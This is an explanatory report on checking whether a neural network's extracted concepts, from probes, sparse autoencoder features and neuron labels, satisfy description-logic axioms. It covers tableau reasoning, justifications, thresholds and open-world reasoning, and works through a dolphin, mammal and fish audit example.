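# Checking whether a model's internal concepts obey logical constraints

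## What does it mean for a concept to obey a logical constraint?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. It learns from examples, and nobody writes concepts like "dolphin" or "mammal" into it, but researchers still find patterns inside trained networks that track such concepts fairly well. Once they have found a dolphin pattern and a mammal pattern in the same network, they can check whether the two relate to each other the way dolphins and mammals do. Every dolphin is a mammal, and nothing is both a mammal and a fish. If the dolphin pattern appears on inputs where the mammal pattern is missing, there is an error either in the network or in the researchers' interpretation of it.

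Description logics are formal languages for stating relations of this kind. They come from knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with writing knowledge in a form that programs can reason over. People use them to write many ontologies, which are sets of statements (axioms) about how the concepts of a field relate. To audit a network, one would extract its concepts and use a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from a set of axioms, to check whether they contradict a human-written reference ontology. The usefulness of the audit depends on what counts as a concept inside a network and what exactly a constraint requires of it.

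### Finding concepts in activations

For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers, its activations. If the list has a thousand entries, each input corresponds to one point in a thousand-dimensional space. An extracted concept is a direction, a classifier or a single unit in that space that researchers have labeled with a human word.

The simplest candidate is a single unit. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a method called network dissection, which Bau and colleagues developed for image networks. The researchers start with images in which people have outlined, say, every head. They run the images through the network and record where in each image a given unit responds. Then they apply a cutoff, so that each location counts as either on or off, and compare the "on" region M(x) with the outlined region L(x). The score is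 the total overlap divided by the total area that either region covers:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

If the score is high enough, the unit gets the label "head". The researcher picks two cutoffs, one for when the unit counts as on and one for when the overlap is good enough.

Many concepts aren't represented by a single unit, so researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from the activations of a whole layer. To build a probe for "striped", a researcher feeds the network images with and without stripes, collects the activations, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the network's "striped" direction, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector. The inputs on the positive side of the boundary form the concept's extension, the set of things it applies to.

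Lee and colleagues use "probing" only for classifiers that assign one of several labels, and treat concept activation vectors, which use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each concept, as a different method. This report calls both "probes", but an auditor needs a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept to learn about the network. A classifier that must assign exactly one of "dolphin", "mammal" and "fish" can never label an input both "mammal" and "fish", whatever the network is like inside. It also can't label a dolphin both "dolphin" and "mammal". Checking constraints between such labels therefore tests only the design of the classifier.

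A probe starts from a human concept and searches for a matching direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions that researchers name afterward. An SAE is a second, smaller model that learns, without labels, to reconstruct a network's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active for any one input. Researchers hope that each unit, called a feature, will respond to one recognizable thing, and they name it after looking at the inputs that activate it.

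Labelling a unit with a word can introduce errors. Lee and colleagues describe an automated method for labelling units in image networks, CLIP-Dissect, which collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, uses a separate vision-language model to compare them with 20,000 common English words, and takes the best match as the label. But one word may summarize a unit badly. Mu and colleagues got a closer fit when they allowed Boolean combinations of concepts as labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", than when they used single concepts. If an auditor labelled that unit "water" and tested it against the axiom that every sea is water, blue seas would violate the axiom. The violation would come from the wrong label rather than from the network, because the unit never represented water in general.

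### Answers, extracted concepts and concepts in use

People who ask whether a model "has coherent concepts" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A claim that a model's concepts obey a logical constraint may be about the model's answers. One can ask a language model whether dolphins are mammals and whether anything is both a mammal and a fish, then check whether the replies are consistent. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a test close to this. It asked twelve language models to identify the 2,771 axioms in nine existing ontologies, on subjects from railways to pizza, including axioms for subclasses and for disjoint classes. The replies were scored with F1, which combines the share of proposed axioms that are correct with the share of correct axioms that the model proposed, and equals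 1 for a perfect reply. On subclass axioms the score reached 0.642 for an ontology about people and their relationships, but only 0.218 for one about music. Newer models may well do better, but F1 measures a model's agreement with the people who wrote the ontology rather than whether its answers are consistent. A model could leave out half of the axioms without contradicting itself, or recite all of them because the file was in its training data.

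The question may instead concern the extracted concepts, in this case whether the mammal probe fires on every input where the dolphin probe does. The probes can violate this constraint even when the network's answers are all correct. For example, a mammal probe trained mostly on photographs of cows, dogs and deer may well learn to detect legs and grass. It will then fail to fire on dolphins, even though the network itself classifies dolphins as mammals every time it is asked.

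Or they may mean the concepts that the network uses to compute its output. Researchers train a probe separately from the network, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept and that the network ignores. To find out whether the network uses what the probe detects, one has to change an activation and observe what happens to the output. The survey gives several examples of such interventions. Bau and colleagues switched off the "tree" units in an image generator and got scenes with fewer trees. Dai and colleagues suppressed or doubled the activations of particular neurons in BERT, a language model, and measured how its accuracy on factual statements changed. Finlayson and colleagues gave a neuron the activation it would have had if the subject of the sentence had been plural, and measured how the model's choice of verb form shifted.

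It's less obvious what a constraint means for concepts in this last sense, because "Every dolphin is a mammal" is a claim about sets and an intervention produces an effect. One plausible translation is that strengthening the dolphin concept should make the network treat the input as a mammal too, but this assumes something about how the network ought to work that doesn't follow from the logic. Constraints apply much more directly to extracted concepts, because a yes-or-no probe gives a set of inputs and description logic is about sets.

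### The language of description logic

Description logics date from the mid-1980s and are one of the main foundations of OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) explains that most description logics are fragments of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), chosen so that a program can always determine in finite time whether one statement follows from others.

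There are three kinds of names. *Concepts* stand for sets of things, such as Dolphin. *Roles* stand for relations between two things, such as livesIn. *Individual names* stand for single things, such as flipper. Concepts and roles can be combined into more complex concepts using a few symbols. An interpretation gives all of these their meaning. It consists of a non-empty set Δ (the domain, containing everything under discussion) and a mapping that assigns each concept a subset of Δ, each role a set of pairs from Δ, and each individual name an element of Δ.

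| Expression | Reading | Set it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | everything | Δ |
| ⊥ | nothing | the empty set |
| ¬C | not a C | Δ without the members of C |
| C ⊓ D | both C and D | the intersection of C and D |
| C ⊔ D | C or D (or both) | the union of C and D |
| ∃r.C | has an r that is a C | all x that stand in relation r to some member of C |
| ∀r.C | has only Cs as r | all x whose r-partners are all members of C |

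Mammal ⊓ ∃livesIn.Sea is the set of mammals that live in some sea. The logic with all of these symbols is called ALC and is a common baseline. A smaller logic, EL, has only ⊤, ⊓ and ∃.

Axioms come in two main groups. The TBox holds general statements about concepts, of the form C ⊑ D, which means that everything in C is also in D. The ABox holds facts about individuals, such as Dolphin(flipper) or livesIn(flipper, atlantic). Disjointness can also be written with ⊑. For example, Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for the empty set, means that nothing is both a mammal and a fish.

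An axiom C ⊑ D holds in an interpretation if the set for C is a subset of the set for D. Take a domain of three animals, 1, 2 and 3, and let Dolphin be {1}, Mammal {1, 2} and Fish {3}. Then Dolphin ⊑ Mammal holds, and so does Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥. If we shrink Mammal to {2}, Dolphin ⊑ Mammal fails because animal 1 is in Dolphin but not in Mammal. In much of an audit, the auditor checks axioms in the same way, using the sets that the extracted concepts pick out from a collection of inputs.

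More generally, a reasoner checks whether a statement follows from an ontology. An interpretation in which all the ontology's axioms hold is called a model of that ontology (unrelated to language models). A statement follows from the ontology if it holds in every one of its models. An ontology with no models is inconsistent.

The names in the axioms have no built-in meaning. Krötzsch and colleagues stress that all the information the logic has about a symbol like "julia" comes from the axioms. The same holds for "Dolphin", which one could replace with "X17" throughout without changing any conclusion. Similarly, an SAE feature's label makes no difference to what the network computes.

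Description logics also treat missing information as unknown rather than false, which is called the open-world assumption. Krötzsch and colleagues contrast this with databases, where a rule that all sons are male would produce an error if someone entered John as a son without recording that he is male. A description logic reasoner would instead infer that John is male. Likewise, given Dolphin ⊑ Mammal and the fact Dolphin(flipper), a reasoner infers that Flipper is a mammal. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also contains ¬Mammal(flipper). An auditor whose mammal probe does not fire on a picture of a dolphin therefore has to decide whether that means "not a mammal" or no evidence either way. The reasoner finds a violation only on the first reading.

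Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari give an example with roles in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026). In their small music ontology, artists and record labels are disjoint, and only artists can influence or be influenced. Suppose a neural network reads a biography and predicts that Dischord Records, a label, influenced The Smiths. This implies that Dischord Records is an artist. That contradicts the ontology's facts, which list it as a label, even though the network never explicitly predicted that a label is an artist. Detecting the contradiction takes an inference step, which gives a reasoner an advantage over a list of forbidden pairs.

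All of this assumes that a thing either belongs to a set or doesn't, but activations come in degrees. Fuzzy logics and logics of typicality relax this assumption.

### Subsumption, disjointness and satisfiability

Three properties do most of the work in what follows. Fix an ontology T.

- A concept C is *satisfiable* if C has at least one member in at least one model of T.
- B *subsumes* A, written A ⊑ B, if A is a subset of B in every model of T.
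- A and B are *disjoint* if they have no member in common in any model of T.

A test for satisfiability is enough to check subsumption and disjointness too. The concept A ⊓ ¬B covers the things that are A but not B. In any given model, its set is empty exactly when A is a subset of B. Since this holds in every model, A ⊑ B follows from T exactly when A ⊓ ¬B is unsatisfiable. Similarly, A and B are disjoint exactly when A ⊓ B is unsatisfiable.

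Baader and Sattler (2000), in *An Overview of Tableau Algorithms for Description Logics*, mention that this reduction was the reason for adding negation to ALC. Dolphin ⊓ ¬Mammal describes a counterexample to "every dolphin is a mammal", so a program proves the axiom by trying to construct a counterexample and showing that every attempt must fail.

### A contradiction about dolphins

Here is an ontology with a mistake in it:

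1. Dolphin ⊑ Mammal
2. Dolphin ⊑ Fish
3. Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥

Each axiom seems plausible alone, but together they imply that nothing can be a dolphin. A tableau algorithm can show this mechanically. It starts with an individual x, assumes that x is a dolphin, and works out what else must be true of x, keeping a list of the concepts x belongs to. If the list ever contains ⊥, or both A and ¬A for some concept A, there is a clash and the attempt to construct a dolphin has failed.

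The axioms enter through a rule that *Category-theoretical Semantics of the Description Logic ALC* (2021) gives in compact form: for each axiom E ⊑ F, add ¬E ⊔ F to the list of every individual. This is only a restatement, since "every E is an F" means that any given thing is either not an E or is an F. For the disjointness axiom it gives ¬(Mammal ⊓ Fish) ⊔ ⊥, which simplifies to ¬Mammal ⊔ ¬Fish. So the list for x begins as

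Dolphin, ¬Dolphin ⊔ Mammal, ¬Dolphin ⊔ Fish, ¬Mammal ⊔ ¬Fish.

Where there is an "or", the algorithm makes two copies of the list and tries one option in each.

- From ¬Dolphin ⊔ Mammal: the option ¬Dolphin clashes with Dolphin. The other option adds Mammal.
- From ¬Dolphin ⊔ Fish: again ¬Dolphin clashes with Dolphin. The other option adds Fish.
- From ¬Mammal ⊔ ¬Fish: the option ¬Mammal clashes with Mammal, and the option ¬Fish clashes with Fish.

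No copies remain. Every way of making x a dolphin has ended in a clash, so Dolphin is unsatisfiable.

Without the disjointness axiom, the run stops with Dolphin, Mammal and Fish on the list and no clash. This list describes a model with one inhabitant, which is a dolphin, a mammal and a fish. Baader and Sattler show that this always works for ALC. Any finished list without a clash provides an example of an interpretation, and if every list clashes, that proves no interpretation exists.

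Roles make the procedure longer. When x has ∃r.C on its list, the algorithm creates a new individual y, relates x to y by r, and puts C on y's list. This can go on forever. With the axiom Mammal ⊑ ∃hasMother.Mammal, for example, every mammal must have a mother that is a mammal, and that mother must have one too. The standard remedy is blocking, which means that if everything on a new individual's list is already on an earlier individual's list, the algorithm stops expanding the new one and reuses the earlier one's partners. In this case the result is a finite model in which some animal is its own mother, which is biologically impossible but which no axiom rules out.

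### Unsatisfiable is not yet inconsistent

An ontology can be consistent even if it makes dolphins impossible. In any world without dolphins, the set for Dolphin is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so Dolphin ⊑ Mammal and Dolphin ⊑ Fish both hold. As long as no animal in that world is both a mammal and a fish, all three axioms are true, so the ontology has a model.

Adding the fact Dolphin(flipper) makes the ontology inconsistent, because every model must now contain a dolphin and no model can. *Practical Tableau-based Reasoning in Description Logics* (Klinov and Parsia, 2013) states the general rule that a concept C is satisfiable with respect to an ontology exactly when the ontology stays consistent after adding a new individual that belongs to C. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (Lambrix, 2019) calls a TBox *incoherent* if it contains an unsatisfiable concept and *inconsistent*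 if it has no model.

Every statement follows from an inconsistent ontology, because a statement follows when it is true in all models of the ontology, and an inconsistent ontology has no models. A reasoner will therefore confirm any statement, including false ones. An auditor who combines thousands of observations from a network with a strict reference ontology should expect at least one clash, after which the reasoner's answers to further questions about the combined ontology carry no information. The auditor therefore needs a way to isolate the clashes.

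An unsatisfiable concept has a more local effect, making every concept beneath it unsatisfiable too. If Dolphin is unsatisfiable and the ontology contains BottlenoseDolphin ⊑ Dolphin, then no bottlenose dolphin can exist either. Lambrix mentions that the TAMBIS ontology has 144 unsatisfiable concepts, and notes that reasoners can return long lists in which most concepts are unsatisfiable only because of a few root concepts.

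A concept with no members in the test data also counts as a subset of any other concept, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If an extracted "dolphin" feature never activates on any test input, it satisfies both Dolphin ⊑ Mammal and Dolphin ⊑ Teapot. A subsumption check is therefore informative only if the narrower concept has members in the test data, and an audit should report how many.

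### Which axiom has to go

The source of a contradiction can be identified by finding a *justification*. A justification for an unsatisfiable concept is a set of axioms that makes the concept unsatisfiable, but no longer does so if any axiom is removed. In the dolphin ontology, the justification consists of all three axioms. Without Dolphin ⊑ Mammal, dolphins can be fish and not mammals; without Dolphin ⊑ Fish, they can be mammals and not fish; and without the disjointness axiom, they can be both.

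In an ontology with thousands of axioms, a justification makes the error findable. Lambrix describes two ways to compute one. In the glass-box approach, the program tracks which axioms contributed to the clashes in the tableau. In the black-box approach, the program uses the reasoner without inspecting its internal steps. It adds axioms to an empty set until the concept becomes unsatisfiable, then removes the unnecessary ones.

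A concept can have several justifications, and a repair has to break each one by deleting at least one of its axioms. There are usually many ways to do this, all logically acceptable. Lambrix works through an abstract ontology of ten axioms in which two concepts are unsatisfiable. The contradictions arise from two minimal sets, one of three axioms (built much like the dolphin example) and one of four, with no axiom in common. Picking one axiom from each gives 3 × 4 = 12 possible repairs. The example also specifies which axioms a domain expert would accept as true, and by that standard one axiom in the set of three and two in the set of four are false. So only 2 of the 12 repairs delete just false axioms, and the other 10 each delete at least one true axiom.

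In the dolphin example, everyone knows which axiom to drop because they know the biology. Lambrix observes that most existing repair methods use logic alone, without consulting an expert, and so may remove correct axioms. The expert need not be perfect. In tests on aligning ontologies with each other, simulated experts who were wrong up to 30% of the time still helped overall.

An auditor of a neural network has a harder job than an ontology engineer. Suppose the disjointness axiom comes from the reference ontology and the other two statements come from the network, because its dolphin feature activates only when its mammal and fish features are both active. The justification is the same three statements. The network may really classify dolphins as fish. But someone may also have labeled a feature for streamlined animals in water as "fish", or the cutoff for counting the feature as active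 may have been too low. The justification identifies statements that can't all be true, but working out which are wrong takes evidence from outside the logic.

### What the reasoning costs

Reasoning can take longer in a more expressive logic. Baader and Sattler report that testing satisfiability in ALC without axioms is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the concept, though the running time may still grow very quickly. With general axioms like those in the dolphin example, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the ontology. Baader and Sattler also report that optimized tableau systems perform much better in practice than these worst cases.

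EL avoids the explosion because it has no "or" and no negation, so the reasoner never has to split into cases. Krötzsch and colleagues note that the standard reasoning tasks take only polynomial time. They remain polynomial after adding ⊥, which is all that disjointness requires. *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning* (2023) gives the grammar of the resulting logic, and all three dolphin axioms fit that grammar.

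SNOMED CT, a terminology for clinical records, is the usual example of why this is useful. Its definitions use a logic of the EL family. According to SNOMED International's *description logic* glossary entry, software classifiers apply the rules of the logic to these definitions, which lets the maintainers confirm that the terminology is logically sound. They have to do so often. The *SNOMED CT International Edition* page of the US National Library of Medicine, which distributes the releases, lists a new one for every month of 2026 up to November.

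A reference ontology for auditing a network would consist mostly of hierarchy and disjointness axioms, so it too would fit into EL with ⊥, and reasoning over it should take little compute. The only missing feature seems to be negation, which the auditor needs to record that a picture is *not* a mammal according to the probe. A simple workaround is to introduce a new concept NonMammal, add the axiom NonMammal ⊓ Mammal ⊑ ⊥, and assert NonMammal of every input where the lack of a positive result from the probe should count as a "no".

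## How are a network's activations turned into statements a reasoner can test?

A reasoner takes axioms and facts, such as Dolphin ⊑ Mammal and Dolphin(flipper), but a probe or an SAE feature produces a number. An auditor has to make several choices to turn these numbers into axioms and facts, and those choices can affect the result as much as the network does.

### The audit step by step

An audit of an image network could go like this:

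1. Choose a reference ontology. It needs disjointness axioms as well as subclass axioms, because positive facts can never contradict an ontology that has only subclass axioms.
2. For each concept in the ontology, train a probe or find an SAE feature.
3. Set a threshold for each extracted concept, above which it counts as applying.
4. Run a collection of test pictures through the network and record which concepts apply to which pictures. Each "yes" becomes a fact, such as Dolphin(picture7).
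5. Estimate axioms from this table. If Mammal applies to nearly every picture to which Dolphin applies, add Dolphin ⊑ Mammal to the list of axioms that the network seems to follow.
6. Give the reasoner the reference ontology together with the facts or the estimated axioms, and ask it for contradictions.
7. Compute a justification for each contradiction, and note which of its statements came from people and which from the network.

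In step 4, the auditor must decide what the individuals are, because picture7 is a picture, not an animal. If the probes detect which kinds of animal a picture *contains*, a photograph of a dolphin chasing herring is correctly labeled both "Mammal" and "Fish". The axiom Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥ is about animals. For pictures, the matching concepts are ∃shows.Mammal and ∃shows.Fish, and no axiom prevents a picture from belonging to both, so the auditor needs pictures of one animal each to test disjointness. Subsumption is less affected by this problem, because if every dolphin is a mammal, every picture that shows a dolphin also shows a mammal.

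The thresholds in step 3 matter a lot when a concept is rare. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) pick the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true cases the detector catches and the share of other cases it correctly leaves out. Suppose a dolphin probe reaches 95% on both, and 100 out of 10,000 pictures show dolphins. The probe fires on 95 dolphins and 495 other things, so 84% of the "dolphins" in the table aren't dolphins. If some of these false dolphins are boats, and the mammal probe correctly doesn't fire on them, each boat will look like a violation of Dolphin ⊑ Mammal.

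### Mapping networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) carried out much of this procedure on a small scale in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*. They wrote an ontology for synthetic pictures of trains, in which a passenger car is a wagon containing a circle, a freight train has at least two freight wagons, and concepts like these build up to three top-level ones, TypeA, TypeB and TypeC. They trained three image networks, one to recognize each type, to an accuracy of about 99%. They gave the networks only the type labels during training, not the ontology or the intermediate concepts.

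A *mapping network* is a small classifier that takes activations from the main network and outputs whether one ontology concept applies to the picture. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used either a single neuron or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, and trained on 800 labeled pictures. The three-layer version can detect patterns that a linear probe can't, so it might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the activations. For comparison, they trained ordinary image networks to recognize the same concepts directly from the pictures. The mapping networks usually did better, especially with few examples, so the main network had probably already computed much of what was needed to recognize the concepts. For "war train", a procedure for discarding unneeded inputs reduced the number of activations used from 10,480 to 4, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%.

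Extraction worked best for concepts that were relevant to the network's task. Here, a concept is relevant to TypeB if adding "x belongs to this concept" to some set of facts makes TypeB(x) follow when it didn't before. The concept of a car with an open roof has no bearing on any of the three types, and no mapping network could extract it. This limits which ontologies are suitable for an audit. If the network doesn't use a concept, the probe for it will mostly guess, and any violations it produces won't be evidence about the network's coherence.

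Once the mapping networks have run, the rest is description logic. For one picture, i1, they gave the facts

¬PassengerTrain(i1), LongTrain(i1), FreightTrain(i1).

The ontology defines a LongFreightTrain as anything that is both a LongTrain and a FreightTrain, and TypeB as anything that is a PassengerTrain or a LongFreightTrain. So TypeB(i1) follows from the two positive facts and the two definitions, which together form its justification. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite computed justifications for 1,000 pictures for each of three networks. For 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of the pictures, every justification relied only on correctly extracted concepts.

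De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used this setup to explain the networks' outputs, but it would also work for an audit that looks for contradictions. If the network had output "not type B" for this picture, that answer would have contradicted the extracted concepts, and the justification would have narrowed the search for the error to four statements and the answer itself. They expect inconsistent results in less controlled settings and mention methods that restore consistency by removing as few observations as possible, though an auditor would want to study the inconsistencies before removing anything.

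### Concept induction

Concept induction starts from a neuron and searches for a description-logic expression that fits the inputs that activate it. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, gave a search program a set P of pictures that strongly activate a neuron, a set N of pictures that barely activate it or don't activate it at all, and a background ontology K that includes facts about what each picture shows. The program looks for an expression E such that E(p) follows from K for every picture p in P, and E(q) does not follow for any picture q in N. If no expression manages this, the program returns approximations, which Dalal and colleagues ranked by coverage:

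coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ contains the pictures in P for which E follows, and Z₂ the pictures in N for which it doesn't.

They applied the method to a layer of 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, P held the pictures that produced at least 80% of its highest activation, and N held those that produced 20% or less. K was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, linked to the pictures through the objects people had marked in them. For neuron 1, the best expression was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

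To test the labels, they searched Google Images for each one and ran the new pictures through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated its neuron, and 20 labels passed. On pictures they had set aside, 19 of these 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own label than to pictures of the others. The exception was the neuron for "building".

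High coverage was a poor predictor of which labels would pass. "Plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but under 4% of the new pictures activated its neuron. The formula may be part of the reason, because with 10 pictures in P and 990 in N, an expression that applies to no picture has a coverage of 0.99.

The percentages that Dalal and colleagues report also conflict with their definition of "activated", which is reaching 80% of the neuron's highest activation (8.72 for neuron 1). They report that 91% of the crosswalk pictures they had set aside reached this value, but also that the median activation on those pictures was 4.13, and these can't both be true. Across the 20 neurons, the median for pictures of other things is zero exactly where fewer than half of those pictures count as activating the neuron, as one would expect if any activation above zero had counted. The labels may therefore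 have passed a weaker test than the stated one, though the significance tests compare the activations themselves and don't depend on the cutoff.

Many of the confirmed neurons also respond to pictures of other things. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responded to 96% of the pictures for its own label and 85% of the pictures for other labels. A neuron that responds this broadly can distort an audit. If it represents the narrower concept in a subsumption axiom, the axiom will seem to fail on pictures that don't show that concept. If it represents the broader one, almost every picture counts as an instance and the axiom holds trivially.

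Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, that concept induction was competitive with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 for labeling neurons. They used the same bare hierarchy as background knowledge, and mention that DL-Learner, a program that can handle richer axioms, doesn't quite scale to an ontology of this size.

### Exact learning

Exact learning uses a model's answers, not its activations, so it can't show how the model represents anything internally. In this framework, which Dana Angluin introduced, a learner tries to recover an ontology by questioning a teacher. A *membership query* asks whether a given axiom holds. An *equivalence query* asks whether the learner's draft is equivalent to the teacher's ontology and, if not, requests a counterexample. Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Exact Learning of Lightweight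 Description Logic Ontologies* that polynomially many queries of polynomial size are not enough to learn every EL ontology.

Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, used language models as the teacher that answers a learning algorithm's queries. A membership query becomes a question such as "Can Algae be considered a subcategory of Plant?" An equivalence query, which checks whether the draft ontology matches the target, can't be translated this way, so they generated random axioms, asked the model about each one, and looked for an answer that disagreed with the draft. Learning theory suggests a sample of at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε axioms, where |H| is the number of possible ontologies, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Their animal ontology has 12 axioms, and its vocabulary allows 6,936 possible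 axioms, so they took |H| to be 6,936¹². With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives (12 × 8.84 + 2.30)/0.2, or about 542 questions.

The four models tested were open models, all much weaker than current ones. Mixtral had the best result on the animal ontology, with an F1 score of 0.779. Some of the models too often accepted false statements. Averaged over five small ontologies, the ontologies learned from Llama 3 contained 95% of the correct axioms, but only 22% of the axioms in them were correct.

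Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi (2024) had already measured logical inconsistencies in language models' answers to such questions. When a model affirms A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C but denies A ⊑ C, they count A ⊑ C as affirmed. This makes sense for building an ontology, but it removes the inconsistency that an audit is meant to find. Their version of EL also lacks ⊥, so the learned axioms can never contradict each other. All of them hold in a world with a single individual that belongs to every concept and stands in every role to itself.

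Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, used a language that does include ⊥. A Horn rule states that if certain things hold together, then one further thing holds, which may be ⊥ (a contradiction). They queried four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in blanks, with sentences of the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", and recorded whether "He" or "She" received the higher probability. With the largest budget of queries, they extracted the rules nurse ∧ male → ⊥ and mathematician ∧ female → ⊥ from all four models in all ten runs.

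In description logic, the rule about nurses is Nurse ⊓ Male ⊑ ⊥, meaning that no nurse is male. A single male nurse contradicts it, and the researchers' data include one, a man born in Germany in 1905. For him, a RoBERTa model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%. So the rule overstates what the model has learned. A model that guesses "She" because most nurses are women produces the same rule as a model that treats male nurses as impossible.

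### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has probes for Dolphin, Mammal and Fish at one layer of an image network, and each test picture shows one animal. Dolphin fires on 200 pictures. Mammal fires on 150 of these, Fish on 60, and both on 25. The 200 pictures then split up as follows:

| | Fish fires | Fish is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal fires | 25 | 125 |
| Mammal is silent | 35 | 15 |

The degree of a subsumption is the share of the narrower concept's members that also belong to the broader one:

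deg(C ⊑ D) = |C ∩ D| / |C|

For Dolphin ⊑ Mammal this is 150/200 = 0.75, and for Dolphin ⊑ Fish it is 60/200 = 0.30. Strictly, both axioms fail, since one exception is enough to falsify an axiom. The disjointness axiom, Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥, has 25 violations among the dolphin pictures, and there may be more among the pictures where Dolphin is inactive.

Few real probes satisfy an axiom without exceptions, so the auditor accepts any subsumption with a degree of at least 0.7. This layer then yields Dolphin ⊑ Mammal but not Dolphin ⊑ Fish. The result is coherent with the disjointness axiom from the reference ontology.

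Next, the auditor trains another Fish probe on a later layer, and it fires on 160 of the same 200 pictures. The degree of Dolphin ⊑ Fish is now 0.80, so the auditor accepts that axiom too. The accepted axioms now make dolphins both mammals and fish, but under the reference ontology nothing can be both, so the reasoner reports that Dolphin is unsatisfiable. The justification contains one axiom from each layer and one from the reference ontology.

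The data do contain a conflict. Mammal fires on 150 of the 200 pictures and the later Fish probe on 160, so both must fire on at least 110. But the data don't support the claim that "nothing can be a dolphin", because Mammal may fire on up to 40 pictures where the later Fish probe is correctly silent. The contradiction also depends on giving both Fish probes the same name. They disagree on at least 100 pictures, which is a good reason to doubt that they detect the same thing. If the auditor had called them Fish₁ and Fish₂, and matched only Fish₁ to the reference ontology, no contradiction would have followed.

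### Where contradictions come from

The thresholded outputs of a single layer can't contradict each other. Let the domain Δ be the set of test pictures, and let each concept stand for the pictures on which its probe fires. This defines an ordinary description logic interpretation. Some axioms are false in it, but the true ones have it as a model, so they are consistent no matter how badly the network has learned. If the probes for Mammal and Fish fire on the same 25 pictures, those pictures belong to both concepts in the interpretation.

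Checking an axiom against this table is called *model checking*. The table is a single interpretation, so the auditor only has to count the exceptions in it. In *satisfiability checking*, a reasoner has axioms but no interpretation, and determines whether any interpretation could make them all true. Counting is enough to test an axiom that is stated in the reference ontology. A reasoner helps with axioms that follow from the ontology but aren't written in it. For example, an ontology may not mention orcas and sharks together, but if orcas are dolphins, dolphins are mammals, sharks are fish and nothing is both a mammal and a fish, the reasoner can derive that orcas and sharks are disjoint. The auditor can then count the pictures on which the orca and shark probes both fire.

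The table alone cannot produce a contradiction. Adding the reference axiom Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥ produces one for each of the 25 pictures. Adding facts from another source can also produce one, for example when a mammal probe at another layer gives a "no" for a picture where the original probe gives a "yes".

The auditor can also create a contradiction by accepting axioms that have exceptions. Suppose that in a single layer, Mammal and Fish each fire on 150 of the 200 dolphin pictures. Across the whole collection, each fires on 2,000 pictures, and both fire on 150 of the same pictures. The auditor then accepts that dolphins are mammals (0.75), that dolphins are fish (0.75), and that mammals aren't fish (0.925). Together these axioms make Dolphin unsatisfiable, even though they all come from one consistent table.

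### Is a silent probe a "no"?

Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact counts as unknown, but a yes-or-no probe has no output for "unknown". A mammal probe is trained on pictures with and without mammals, so people usually read a low output as a prediction that there is no mammal. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite treated a low output this way when they entered ¬PassengerTrain(i1) as a fact.

In the worked audit, the number of violations depends on whether silence counts as a "no". Suppose the auditor gives the reasoner the first layer's positive facts and a reference ontology with both Dolphin ⊑ Mammal and the disjointness axiom. On the 60 pictures where Dolphin and Fish both fire, the reasoner infers Mammal and finds a clash. It finds no clash on the 15 pictures where Mammal and Fish are both silent, and infers that they show mammals. If silence counts as a "no", those 15 also clash, for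 a total of 75.

Concept induction uses the weaker reading, in which a picture belongs with the negatives if E doesn't follow from K, even if "not E" doesn't follow either. Dalal and colleagues had little choice, because no negation can follow from a bare hierarchy and a list of the objects in each picture. As a result, if the annotators overlooked a crosswalk, the picture counts as one without a crosswalk.

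One compromise is to use two thresholds. The auditor records probe outputs above the upper threshold as facts and those below the lower one as negated facts, and records nothing for those in between. The reasoner then treats the unrecorded statements as unknown, which is appropriate when the probe's output doesn't clearly favor either answer.

### Has anyone run the whole procedure?

A brief search found no published audit of a large model that covers all of these steps, from activations to a reference ontology, a reasoner and justifications. Several projects cover some of them.

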